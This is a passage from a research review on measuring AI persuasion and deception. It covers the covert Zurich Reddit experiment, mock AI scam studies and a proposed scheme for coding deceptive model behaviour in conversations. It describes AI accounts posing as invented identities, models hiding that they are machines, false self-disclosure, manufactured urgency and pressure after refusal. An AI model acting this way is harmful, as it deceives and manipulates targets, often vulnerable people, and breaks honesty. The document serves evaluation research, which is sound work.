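The calls to older people were harder to reconcile with these rules. The participants had agreed to join the study of ageing, but Yu and colleagues, with a review board's approval, did not seek further consent for the mock scam because it was deceptive. They planned to debrief everyone and have a specialist talk to them about fraud, but the pandemic disrupted the sessions, which were still going on when the study came out in September 2023, almost two years after the calls. If debriefing justifies deceiving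 people, such a long delay is a serious weakness, especially for the 82 participants with dementia, who may no longer remember the call.

Honeypot researchers also deceive people without their consent, but those people made contact to commit fraud, while the older people in Chicago had done nothing to invite the call.

### The Zurich experiment

The best-known case of missing consent involved opinions rather than money. Researchers at the University of Zurich thought that experiments on AI persuasion were too artificial. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft of their results, notes that such studies often rely on paid participants who know they are being observed. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers therefore tested models on users of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView without telling anyone there. OpenAI had used posts from the same forum in its own tests.

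The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of their system. One version received only the post. Another also received the user's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had inferred from the user's posting history. The third was trained on earlier comments that had changed someone's mind. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, a model chose the best, and a researcher checked that reply before an account posted it as if a person had written it.

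Users of the forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The version with personal details earned a delta for 18% of its comments, the version that saw only the post for 17%, and the third version for 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. Knowing who the user was therefore added only about one percentage point.

The AI's advantage over humans is less certain than it looks. The researchers analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, because they left out posts that users later deleted. They also did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. The Decoder reports that the experiment earned 137 deltas from 1,783 comments in total, or 7.7%, which is lower than any of the three rates in the draft. Leaving out the deleted posts may explain much of the gap.

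The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in late April. The accounts' invented identities caused much of the anger that followed. They included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) found that 42.9% of the 1,532 comments it analysed claimed a personal, professional or social identity in the first person. Much of the experiment therefore measured deception as well as argument.

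Critics raised several objections:

- **Consent.** Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without consent was "low risk". The researchers had also told the profiling model, falsely, that the users had agreed to take part, as reported in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.
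- **Harm to the forum.** Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were debating with humans, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't.
- **Permission.** The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. The forum banned AI-generated comments, and this team had not asked.
- **Privacy.** Swissinfo reported concerns that profiling users might have broken data protection law.

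The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, and that the team had checked every comment for harm. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university at first supported publication because it judged the insights important and the risks minimal.

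Its ethics committee had been more cautious. The researchers applied in April 2024, and the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging", according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee advised them to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

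The lead researcher received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was making legal demands. The researchers apologised again, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities first.

The researchers had a good argument for not warning individual users, since a warning would have changed how people read the comments. But that doesn't explain why they didn't ask the moderators, who could have kept the secret. The moderators might have refused, but that would have been a reason not to run the study there. The claim of minimal risk is also weak. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, although she admits she might not have foreseen that as a committee member. The decision not to publish also makes the study harder to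 evaluate, because outside researchers have only a short draft describing one of the few tests of AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study.

### How the rules change the measurement

Researchers can't steal from participants, so they have to replace the most important step of the scam with something harmless. In the texting study, this was a free app. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that used no deception and cut its recordings of scam calls before the caller asked for anything. It could therefore test whether listeners recognised an AI voice, but not whether they would comply. The experiment in *SCRIPTMIND* showed participants a video of a call from a fake prosecutor and questioned them after each of its five stages. Because they were watching a video, participants could not interrupt the caller, ask him questions or hang up.

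Other researchers ask people what they would do. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, 4,100 American adults each heard or read one scam call, and 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. For a call in the cloned voice of a sister in distress, the figure was 36.1%. People may be poor judges of how they would act in a panic, and counting the unsure as compliant raises the rate. Role-play is even less like a real scam. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), 12 people in Munich responded to simulated scams under the fictitious name Max Mustermann, the German equivalent of John Smith. This protects participants, but it also means they don't risk their own savings.

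Gressel and colleagues stopped after seven days to limit emotional attachment. Real romance frauds can last much longer, as "Avery's" did. A week is long enough to build some trust, but too short to show whether a model can keep its story consistent for months or what happens when a target who has already paid begins to have doubts.

Participants in the texting study had to talk to both partners every day, so the model never had to persuade a stranger to reply. An experiment on political views suggests how much this requirement could matter. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a custom-built chatbot for ordinary purposes. The chatbot covertly argued against one group's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had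 one assigned conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The single assigned conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved them by only 0.034. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger, because users seldom choose to have such conversations. In 40% of cases, the quiet chatbot never had an opening to mention the subject. This explains only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their attitudes would still have moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the assigned conversation. The quiet chatbot also made its case only in passing.

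The gap may be smaller for scams, because a fraudster can bring up the subject. But the target still has to respond, and more than two-thirds of the older people in Chicago never spoke to the caller. If only 30% of people replied to the texting model's first message and 46% of those later installed the app, the model would have persuaded about 14% of the people it contacted.

Ten of the 32 people who started the main texting study used their right to withdraw before the end, mainly because they lacked time or interest. The compliance rates of 46% for the model and 18% for the human partners exclude them. If none of them would have installed either app, the rates fall to 31% and 13%. These lower rates are arguably a better guide to how often a real scam would succeed, because a scammer gets nothing from a target who stops replying.

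**Excluding vulnerable people.** Ethics boards are wary of deceiving people who are distressed, ill or unable to give consent, but fraudsters look for such people. Former scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they selected targets for loneliness and lack of scepticism, as well as for money, and dropped the rest early. Healthy volunteers are therefore nearly the opposite of the people a scammer would choose.

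Yu and colleagues included people with dementia, so their published counts show how excluding them would have changed the results. The overall conversion rate would have fallen only slightly, from 16.4% to 16.2%, because most people with dementia never spoke to the caller. Among participants who did speak to the caller, 15 of the 19 with dementia converted (79%), compared with 49% of those without dementia. Nineteen is a small sample, but a study that excluded people with dementia would miss this large difference.

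Asking for consent can put people on their guard. The conspiracy experiments told participants in advance that information in the study might not be accurate, a warning that a real fraudster would not give. But people who know they are in a university study may also assume that nobody will let them come to harm, and may trust a stranger more than they would outside the study.

### Do mock scams understate or overstate the danger?

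Gressel and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both argue that their results are more likely to be too low than too high. Their callers and texting partners were less ruthless than criminals, and their participants were better educated than many victims. The invented retirement agency was also less convincing than a real one would have been, and its caller used none of the pressure common in recordings of calls from fake officials.

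The contrary view is that people comply easily when they lose nothing by it. A sensible person might well install a free app as a small favour to a member of a university's study team. Gressel and colleagues partly accept this objection, saying that their 46% figure reflects trust and does not predict financial loss.

The objection is weaker for the calls to older people, who didn't know about the study and believed their real benefits were involved. Even so, far fewer of them gave part of their Social Security number than talked without scepticism. Some drop was inevitable, because everyone who gave the digits also counted as converted. But the gap was so wide that a headline rate based on the mildest form of compliance is a poor guide to how many people complied in the most serious way.

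The published rates also differ in whom they count and what they count as success, so it makes little sense to rank the scams by them:

| Study | Who counted | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues, AI partner | People who finished a week of required chat | Installing a free app | 46% |
| Yu and colleagues | Everyone the caller tried to reach | Talking without scepticism, or confirming or giving details | 16.4% |
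| Yu and colleagues | Everyone the caller tried to reach | Giving part of a Social Security number | Close to 5% |
| *AI voice phishing* | People who heard or read one scam | Saying "yes" or "unsure" | 16.5% |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Users who did not delete their post | Publicly awarding a delta | 9–18% |

The figure people are most likely to quote, the share of ordinary volunteers who comply with one harmless request, seems more likely to overstate than understate how many would fall for a real scam. It would be surprising if nearly half of the participants had handed their savings to someone they had texted for a week. Mock scams are more likely to understate the harm that a whole fraud operation could do, because such an operation can keep trying for months, choose the most vulnerable targets and pass them to a specialist for the final step. It can also profit from a very low success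 rate, as the US tax scam did, so a mock scam in which only 1% of volunteers complied would not prove safety.

### What evidence would decide

The most direct way to test whether low stakes matter would be to vary the cost of complying. After the same week of conversation, researchers could randomly ask some participants to install a free app, others to give up $5 of their payment, and others to give up $50, then return the money at the debriefing. A drop in compliance from 46% to 40% would mean that low stakes are a minor problem, while a drop to 4% would mean that results from free apps are weak evidence about fraud. Akbulut and colleagues had participants risk small bonuses but did not test how compliance changed with the amount.

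Such a test would need many more people than the texting study had. Researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 46% versus 18%. They would need about 430 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 5%, which is more plausible when complying with a request costs real money.

Researchers could test the effect of time in the same way, by making the request after one day for some participants and after a week or a month for others. A steady rise in compliance with longer delays would support the view that short studies understate the danger. Researchers could also let participants ignore the persuader and count everyone who did, which would show how much required participation inflates the results.

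None of this would establish what people do when their savings are at stake. To find that out, researchers would have to follow participants after a mock scam and check whether those who complied lost more money to real fraud in later years. Bank records, used with participants' permission, would be better evidence than participants' memories. If those who complied were no more likely to lose money than those who refused, the mock scam would be measuring something else, such as politeness or trust in universities.

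Advance consent could make these studies more ethical and more realistic. People could agree to receive a few mock scams at unannounced times over the next year, with the right to withdraw at any time and a prompt explanation after each one. After a few months, many would probably have stopped expecting a call. Researchers could check whether the advance warning still affected participants by randomly varying the delay between consent and the call. If people called after six months complied much more often than those called after a week, the one-week results would have been too low because participants were still on guard.

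## Building a measure from sequences of turns

Experiments and mock scams show how many people a model persuades, but they reveal much less about how it responds when someone questions or refuses it. A test could measure both by dividing each conversation into sequences and recording what the model does in each. No published test seems to do this using conversation analysis of scam calls, so the scheme here is a proposal. Several of its parts come from research on other kinds of talk, and nobody has tried them together.

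### The Conversational Action Test

Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025), in *The conversational action test*, come closest. They compare calls made by Duplex, Google's automated booking system, with similar calls between people. They don't ask whether a listener could tell that Duplex was a machine. They ask whether each action in the call succeeds, such as getting from the greeting to the reason for calling. Their procedure has seven steps:

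1. Choose a setting that conversation analysts have already studied.
2. Collect recordings of the party under test.
3. Collect recordings of people doing the same thing in real life.
4. Transcribe and analyse both sets.
5. Choose practices to compare, and give each a definition and observable criteria.
6. Ask whether the tested party carries out these practices competently, and whether others treat it as competent.
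7. Note any problems that designers could use.

Albert and colleagues examined Duplex's use of a second "hello". In three calls, Duplex answered the receptionist's greeting with "Hello?", as people do when a line seems bad. The receptionist greeted it again, and Duplex then made its request. They call this a "passing device", a way to get through a moment that might expose incompetence, and compare it to Lenny, whose recorded messages about trouble on the line have a similar effect.

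The evidence is thin because Albert and colleagues had only five complete Duplex calls and some fragments, mostly from Google's own publicity and apparently edited. Another limitation is that their test measures competence, which a fraudster needs as much as a booking system does. A measure of deceptive persuasion must also record what the target comes to believe, whether that belief is true, and what the target then does. It needs real calls for comparison, both fraudulent and honest.

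### Repair: does the answer fit the question?

Coders are people or models that sort stretches of talk into categories, or codes. To code repair, they would mark each point where the target signals trouble hearing or understanding, then record whether the model's reply addresses that trouble.

Healey and colleagues describe a protocol for finding repairs. The coder answers a series of yes-or-no questions about each turn to reach a category that shows who raised the problem and who fixed it. Coding four examples takes less than an hour, including instruction, while choosing and analysing the same examples through discussion took about twelve hours. But about a quarter of the protocol's classifications differ from an expert's.

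Some turns are also impossible to code until the other person replies. In one of Healey and colleagues' recordings, two students are designing a flat. One says it should preferably be square, the other says "the mirror", and the first answers, "No, the room." "The mirror" could be a clarification request or a confirmation, and the code for the reply depends on which it was. Coders should therefore wait until a sequence ends before coding any of it.

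The protocol doesn't record what a repair is meant to achieve, so a test for deception needs the extra code for whether the reply fits. In one Duplex call, a reply left part of a misunderstanding unresolved. Duplex asked for a table on "Wednesday the seventh", and the receptionist asked if that was for seven people. Duplex answered that it was for four, but the receptionist still hadn't caught the date and had to ask for it. A fraudster could do something similar on purpose. If the target asked which payment he meant, he might explain how quickly the bank can cancel payments.

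Coders are likely to assume that every poor answer is evasive, even though Duplex had nothing to hide. They can also mistake a target's confusion for resistance. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity to follow persuasion turn by turn. In one conversation about giving to charity, the classifier's estimate of the target's agreeableness fell sharply when the target had only asked a clarifying question. The target's next turn is a useful check, because someone who asks the same thing again probably hasn't had an answer.

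### Rapport: what police informant calls suggest

*The impact of rapport on intelligence yield* (Nunan, Stanier and colleagues, 2020) provides a ready-made scheme for coding rapport. The study coded 105 telephone calls between English police officers and their informants. It counted 19 kinds of behaviour by the officer, grouped under three headings, and compared the totals with the number of relevant details the informant gave.

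| Component | Examples of what coders count | Average per call | Correlation with details gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | "Uh huh", paraphrasing, probing, summarising | 24.8 | 0.83 |
| Positivity | Empathy, humour, using the person's name, sharing something personal | 12.2 | 0.19 |
| Coordination | Agreeing, inviting an account, explaining what happens next | 10.1 | 0.21 |

Listening and probing were strongly linked to how much informants disclosed, but warmth, which most people would look for in a manipulative caller, had little connection with it. A test that scored only warmth might therefore miss a model that is good at drawing out personal details.

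The 0.83 should be read with some caution, though. Longer calls leave room for more attentive behaviour and more detail, and a talkative informant gives the officer more to acknowledge. Probing for detail is also one of the attentive behaviours. The informants already knew their officers and had agreed to help. In a test of models, coders should at least divide the counts by the number of turns.

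The scheme needs two additions to measure deception. Nunan and colleagues count self-disclosure, such as "I have children too", as positivity. That sentence is false when a model says it, and police officers may also use cover stories to protect themselves, so coders should record whether each disclosure is true. They should also record whether a later request relies on the disclosure, as Avery's requests to Mandy relied on his stories about boxing.

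The likely error is scoring ordinary warmth as manipulation. A model that says "I can understand why you might feel nervous" should be coded only as showing empathy.

### Urgency: is the deadline real, and can the target check?

No published scheme for urgency fits scam conversations well, because callers often create urgency without words such as "now". Coders could instead ask four questions:

- Does this turn give the target a reason to think that waiting will be costly?
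- Who brought up the time limit?
- Is the time limit real?
- What does the model do if the target wants to wait or check?

The last question probably separates honest from dishonest urgency best. Suppose a model tells someone that a discounted train fare ends at six o'clock, and she says she wants to ask her sister first. An honest agent might repeat the deadline but tell her that she can find the fare on the railway's website. A manipulative agent would state the same deadline but give her reasons not to ask her sister, making it harder for her to find out whether the deadline is real.

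A coder who knows that the fare is invented will tend to mark too much time pressure. One person should therefore mark the time pressure without knowing which conversations are deceptive, and another should check the marked claims against a list of facts about the scenario. Without this check, honest persuaders will be scored as more deceptive when they mention real urgency.

### Requests: when does a new one begin?

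For each request the model made, coders would record the content and size of the request and how the target responded. The target might comply, stall, refuse outright, ask a question, say nothing or leave. Coders would also record what the model did next.

The hard part is deciding where one request stops and the next starts. When Mr Gupta didn't answer the saleswoman at once, she added an offer of help and then a looser date, so her turns could count as one request or three. Clayman and Heritage (2025) identify incomplete and compound cases like this as a general problem in coding talk in *Coding Social Interaction*. Deppermann and Gubina (2025) point to the related problem of actions that get no response in *Coding actions in social interaction*.

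A workable rule is that a new request begins only after the target has had a chance to respond and has not complied. In speech, that chance could be a silence of at least one second, so the saleswoman's additions count as new requests if she paused that long before them. Fixing the threshold before coding starts matters more than its exact value, because someone who chose it afterwards could change a model's score.

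The most common mistake will probably be counting a bare "okay", like Owen's about the book sale, as compliance. Where possible, coders should record compliance only once the person acts, such as by completing a form or paying test money.

### When the target asks who is calling, or says no

Some of the most informative moments depend on the target. A person may ask who is calling, want time to check, or refuse. For each of these, coders would place the model's response in one of a few categories:

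| What the target does | What the model might do next |
|---|---|
| Asks who is calling, or whether it is a person | Answer truthfully, avoid the question, or give a false identity |
| Asks for time or wants to check | Agree, agree but add a deadline, or discourage it |
| Refuses | Stop, ask why, ask for something smaller, repeat the request, or add pressure |

A model can fail at its task because it is honest about what it is. According to Albert and colleagues, businesses apparently started to ignore Duplex's public calls as spam once it began them by saying that it was Google's automated booking service. A developer who rewarded a model only for completed calls would therefore give it an incentive to hide what it was. Testers should report honesty about identity separately from compliance, so that high or low compliance cannot offset it.

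Coders are likely to make errors here too. "Sorry, who is this?" may be a challenge, or the target may not have caught the name. The same standard applies to the model's answer either way, so coders can score it without deciding what the target meant. A reply like "I'm with the support team" should count as avoidance if the target asked whether they were talking to a person.

Not every participant will raise these challenges. Researchers could instruct some of them to ask who is calling, but people who are acting a part talk differently. Albert and colleagues describe research on "mystery shoppers" who rang a vet's surgery posing as clients. Real pet owners answered questions about their animals fluently, while the shoppers tended to delay or hesitate. It would be better to recruit many participants, wait for the challenges to come up, and use instructed participants only for questions that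 hardly anyone asks.

### Two models with the same success rate

Suppose two models each talk to 200 people, make a request, and make a second request to anyone who resists. Nobody hangs up.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with the first request | 70 of 200 (35%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Resisted the first request | 130 | 170 |
| Complied with the second request | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 50 of 170 (29.4%) |
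| Complied in total | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

An ordinary experiment would report 40% for both and call them equally persuasive. But Model A gets most of its compliance straight away, while Model B gets most of it from people who had resisted. To see this, testers need a separate rate for each request:

rate at request *k* = people who comply at request *k* ÷ people still in the conversation who have not yet complied

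Multiplying the separate rates gives the same total for both models. With Model A, 65% of people resist the first request and 92.3% of those resist the second, so 0.65 × 0.923, or 60%, never comply. With Model B, the figure is 0.85 × 0.706, which is also 60%.

With groups of this size, the gap at the second request is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 4% to 14% for Model A and 23% to 37% for Model B.

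The figures do not establish that Model B is better at wearing people down. Model A had already persuaded 70 people, so the 130 who remained may have been harder to persuade than Model B's remaining 170. If each group of 200 contained 70 easily persuaded people, Model A might persuade all 70 at the first request. Model B might persuade 30 of them at the first request and the other 40 at the second, along with 10 of the harder 130. Model B would then persuade 50 people at the second request, as in the table, even though both models did equally well with the harder 130.

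An experiment could settle this by giving everyone the same first request from the same persuader, then randomly assigning those who resist to Model A or Model B. The two groups would be alike on average, so a difference in compliance would come from what the models did next.

Even without this experiment, a developer could see from the separate rates that the conversation before the first request matters most for Model A, and the response to refusal matters most for Model B.

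### People who hang up

In a real test, some people will leave early. Suppose 70 of the 170 people who resisted Model B's first request hang up before the second. The other 100 hear it, and 50 of them comply. The compliance rate at the second request is now 50%, although the total is still 80 out of 200.

Multiplying the rates as before would now wrongly imply that 42.5% of people (0.85 × 0.50) never comply and 57.5% do. That calculation assumes that the 70 people who hung up would have complied as often as those who stayed. They probably wouldn't have, since hanging up is a strong form of resistance. The correct method is to multiply each rate by the share of the original group who heard that request, then add the results. Here, 15% of the group complied with the first request, and half of the 50% who heard the second complied with it, for a total of 40%.

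Testers should also publish the hang-up rate, which in this example is 70 out of 170, or 41%. A model that pressures people might drive most of them away and still succeed often with the few who stay. The 50% success rate among those who stayed would look less alarming beside the 41% hang-up rate than it would alone.

A lost connection gives no evidence of what the target wanted. If only a few connections are lost, testers can calculate the total twice, first counting every affected target as refusing and then counting them all as complying.

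Data are also missing when a model always accepts the first refusal. It makes no second request, so it has no success rate for second requests, and entering zero would wrongly suggest that it tried again and failed. The useful figure for such a model is how often it asks again after a refusal.

### Tracing belief turn by turn

Compliance rates show when people act but not what they believed at the time. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that could measure those beliefs. Participants rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, then talk with GPT-5, which argues against their initial position. They rate their agreement again after each of its messages.

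Moore and colleagues analysed 255 conversations, most of them short. They sorted the belief ratings of 84 people into two groups. In one, 44 people ended about 4 points closer to the model's position. In the other, 40 people ended about 44 points closer, usually after a large early move and a partial retreat. The average across both groups is about 23 points, but hardly anyone moved by close to that amount. Moore and colleagues caution that the groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall, so finding finer patterns will require more data.

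In a test of deception, targets would rate how strongly they believe the false claim, such as "this caller works for my bank". Researchers could then match each rating to the codes for that turn. If a target's rating rose from 25 to 70 after the model avoided a question about its identity, that turn would be worth reading closely. The ratings would also show which targets complied without believing the story, perhaps to be polite.

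Repeated questions can change what they measure. Moore and colleagues warn that people may hold their answers steady because they keep being asked. The risk is greater in studies of deception, because asking someone five times whether a caller is genuine strongly hints that the caller is not. Researchers could hide the question among others about the conversation, and ask half of the participants only at the end. If both halves finished with similar beliefs and complied equally often, the repeated questions probably had little effect.

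Moore and colleagues also used the method to check simulated targets. They compared GPT-5 with a crude persuader that only repeated, in every message, that the claim was true or that it was false. Ordinary simulated targets moved about 8 to 10 points more for the crude persuader than for GPT-5. In a ranking of six persuaders, the crude one came first with one kind of simulated target, second with another, and last with a new target built to update a set of linked beliefs step by step. A developer could therefore reverse a ranking of models by changing the simulated target. The new target isn't a proven substitute for people. A language model rated its behaviour about as human as the real participants', but the new target predicted particular people's final beliefs only slightly better than the ordinary targets did.

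### Getting coders to agree

A code is of little use if two people apply it differently. Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when a behaviour is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 turns as urgent, but only five of those turns are the same. They agree on 90 turns, including the 85 that neither marked. Two coders who each marked 10 turns at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

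kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. This describes coders who disagree about half of what each of them marked much better than the raw agreement of 0.90 does.

Nunan and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.77 for rapport on 13 calls, so people can apply a detailed scheme consistently. Agreement was lower for broader labels. When Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4 and a person label persuasion strategies as logical, emotional or based on credibility, kappa was only 0.33. Codes such as "avoided the identity question" should be easier to agree on than "appealed to emotion", but this needs testing for each code separately, because a good average could hide one that nobody applies consistently.

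Clayman and Heritage recommend that researchers build categories from close analysis of individual cases, decide what counts as a case, test and refine the system, and only then code the full collection. They also discuss ways to keep coders consistent during coding. If developers repeat a test on each new model, coders need to stay consistent for as long as the test is in use. They could recode the same few old conversations each time, so that developers don't mistake a change in coding habits for a change in the models.

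### Comparing with honest persuaders

Codes for rapport, urgency or repeated requests don't prove manipulation, because honest people do these things too. The measure therefore needs honest conversations as a baseline. The control group in Moore and colleagues' study can't provide one, because its members discussed an unrelated topic. That group helps show that the persuasion changed people's beliefs, but not whether the persuasion was fair. It also had only nine people, judging by the published group sizes.

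One baseline could come from the same model in a true version of the same scenario, where the charity exists and the deadline is real. This controls for the model's usual style, so friendliness doesn't raise the deception score of a model that is friendly to everyone. Another baseline could come from people who persuade for a living, such as charity fundraisers or a bank's fraud team. Researchers would randomly assign participants to honest or deceptive conversations without telling the coders which are which.

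Testers would then report the gap for each code. Suppose coders find warmth in 60% of the deceptive model's turns and 55% of the honest persuaders' turns. Suppose the model also avoids or falsely answers 40% of questions about its identity, compared with 2% for the honest persuaders. Warmth barely distinguishes them, with a gap of 5 points, while the gap for avoided or false answers about identity is 38 points.

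The result depends on which honest persuaders the model is compared with. If the fundraisers were unusually pushy, a pushy model would look normal beside them. Testers should publish the rates as well as the gaps, and not treat "no worse than a salesperson" as proof that a model respects people's choices.

### Does counting lose what matters?

Conversation analysts have argued for decades about whether to count talk in this way. Schegloff (1993), in *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation*, raised questions about the numerator, the denominator and the domain of the data, all of which apply here. The numerator depends on what counts as compliance or a request. The denominator should include only occasions when the event could have happened, so the rate at each request leaves out people who have already complied or left. The domain matters because a rate from paid volunteers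 may not hold for people who answer an unexpected call.

Macbeth makes a more basic objection in *CA and its heresies*, quoting a later passage in which Schegloff calls putting a piece of talk into a category "a taxonomic act, not an analytic one". The category doesn't explain how the speakers brought the event about. Macbeth's main example is a study that divided listeners' blinks into long and short at 410 milliseconds. The researchers chose that threshold, and Macbeth finds no evidence that it meant anything to the people in the conversation.

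Stivers (2015), in *Coding social interaction*, accepts that coding risks flattening complex behaviour into simple labels, but argues that it can stay true to conversation analysis if the codes are based on such analysis. Stivers and Rossi (2025), in *Finding codability*, add that codes are valuable to conversation analysts only if they reflect what the speakers themselves treat as relevant. By that standard, "the target asked again" is a better code than "the model used 12 emotional words". The one-second rule for requests is more doubtful, so researchers should check whether speakers treat a silence of that length as a missing answer.

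Macbeth replies that the questions coding can answer, such as whether a practice varies with age or attitudes, were never conversation analysis's questions. That may be right, but developers still need counts to know whether a new model presses people more often than the last one did. A close reading of a single call can't answer that. The objection does show that counts are poor explanations, so testers should also keep the transcripts and have analysts read some of them closely, especially where a rate has changed.

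Deppermann and Gubina point out that coding schemes usually assign each action a single label, even though speaker and listener may understand it differently. This is a particular problem when coding deception, because a scam depends on that difference. When a fraudster asks about savings, the target hears friendly interest, while the fraudster is preparing the scam. Coders therefore need two labels for each turn, one for how the target took it, judged from the reply, and one for how the persuader later used it.

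### Models that don't persuade like scammers

Codes drawn from scam calls may miss what models do differently. In experiments, models have often persuaded people with large amounts of information, which human scammers seldom do on the phone. Jaipersaud and colleagues also found that signs of persuasion clustered in the middle of conversations between people but in the last one or two turns of conversations written by a model. Some of that difference probably arose because the human conversations averaged 20 turns and included small talk and goodbyes, while the model-written ones were about half as long and went straight to the point.

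Belief tracing can help find the missing codes. Analysts could look for turns that coders left unmarked but after which many targets' beliefs moved sharply, then read those turns for a shared feature. If the turns often contained a lot of invented detail, that feature should become a code. Analysts should also be cautious about shifts during goodbyes, which may not reflect persuasion. In one conversation, the classifier's estimate of successful persuasion rose again when the two people wished each other a nice day, even though the target had clearly refused to give.

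Typed tests also lack timing and voice, so several codes would need changes. Coders would have no overlap to mark, and a delay before a message may only mean that someone is typing. Moore and colleagues included an audio version, but it was still far from a phone call because participants saw a transcript and each clip lasted up to 30 seconds. Even in real calls, timing is hard to interpret. Duplex usually took 0.7 to 0.9 seconds to respond to a receptionist's greeting, and human callers in Albert and colleagues' examples often took less than half a second. But a Google employee making the same kind of booking call took 1.5 seconds. The baseline for voice tests should therefore be honest calls made over the same equipment.

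The last difficulty is that technique may not predict outcome, as Akbulut and colleagues found with their list of manipulative cues. Codes tied to a particular moment might predict outcomes better than counts over a whole conversation, but there is no evidence yet that they do. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a model that responds to a first refusal by stopping, asking for something smaller, or repeating the request. If compliance hardly differed between the last two, the distinction between them would still describe the model's behaviour, but it would not help predict how many people the model could deceive.
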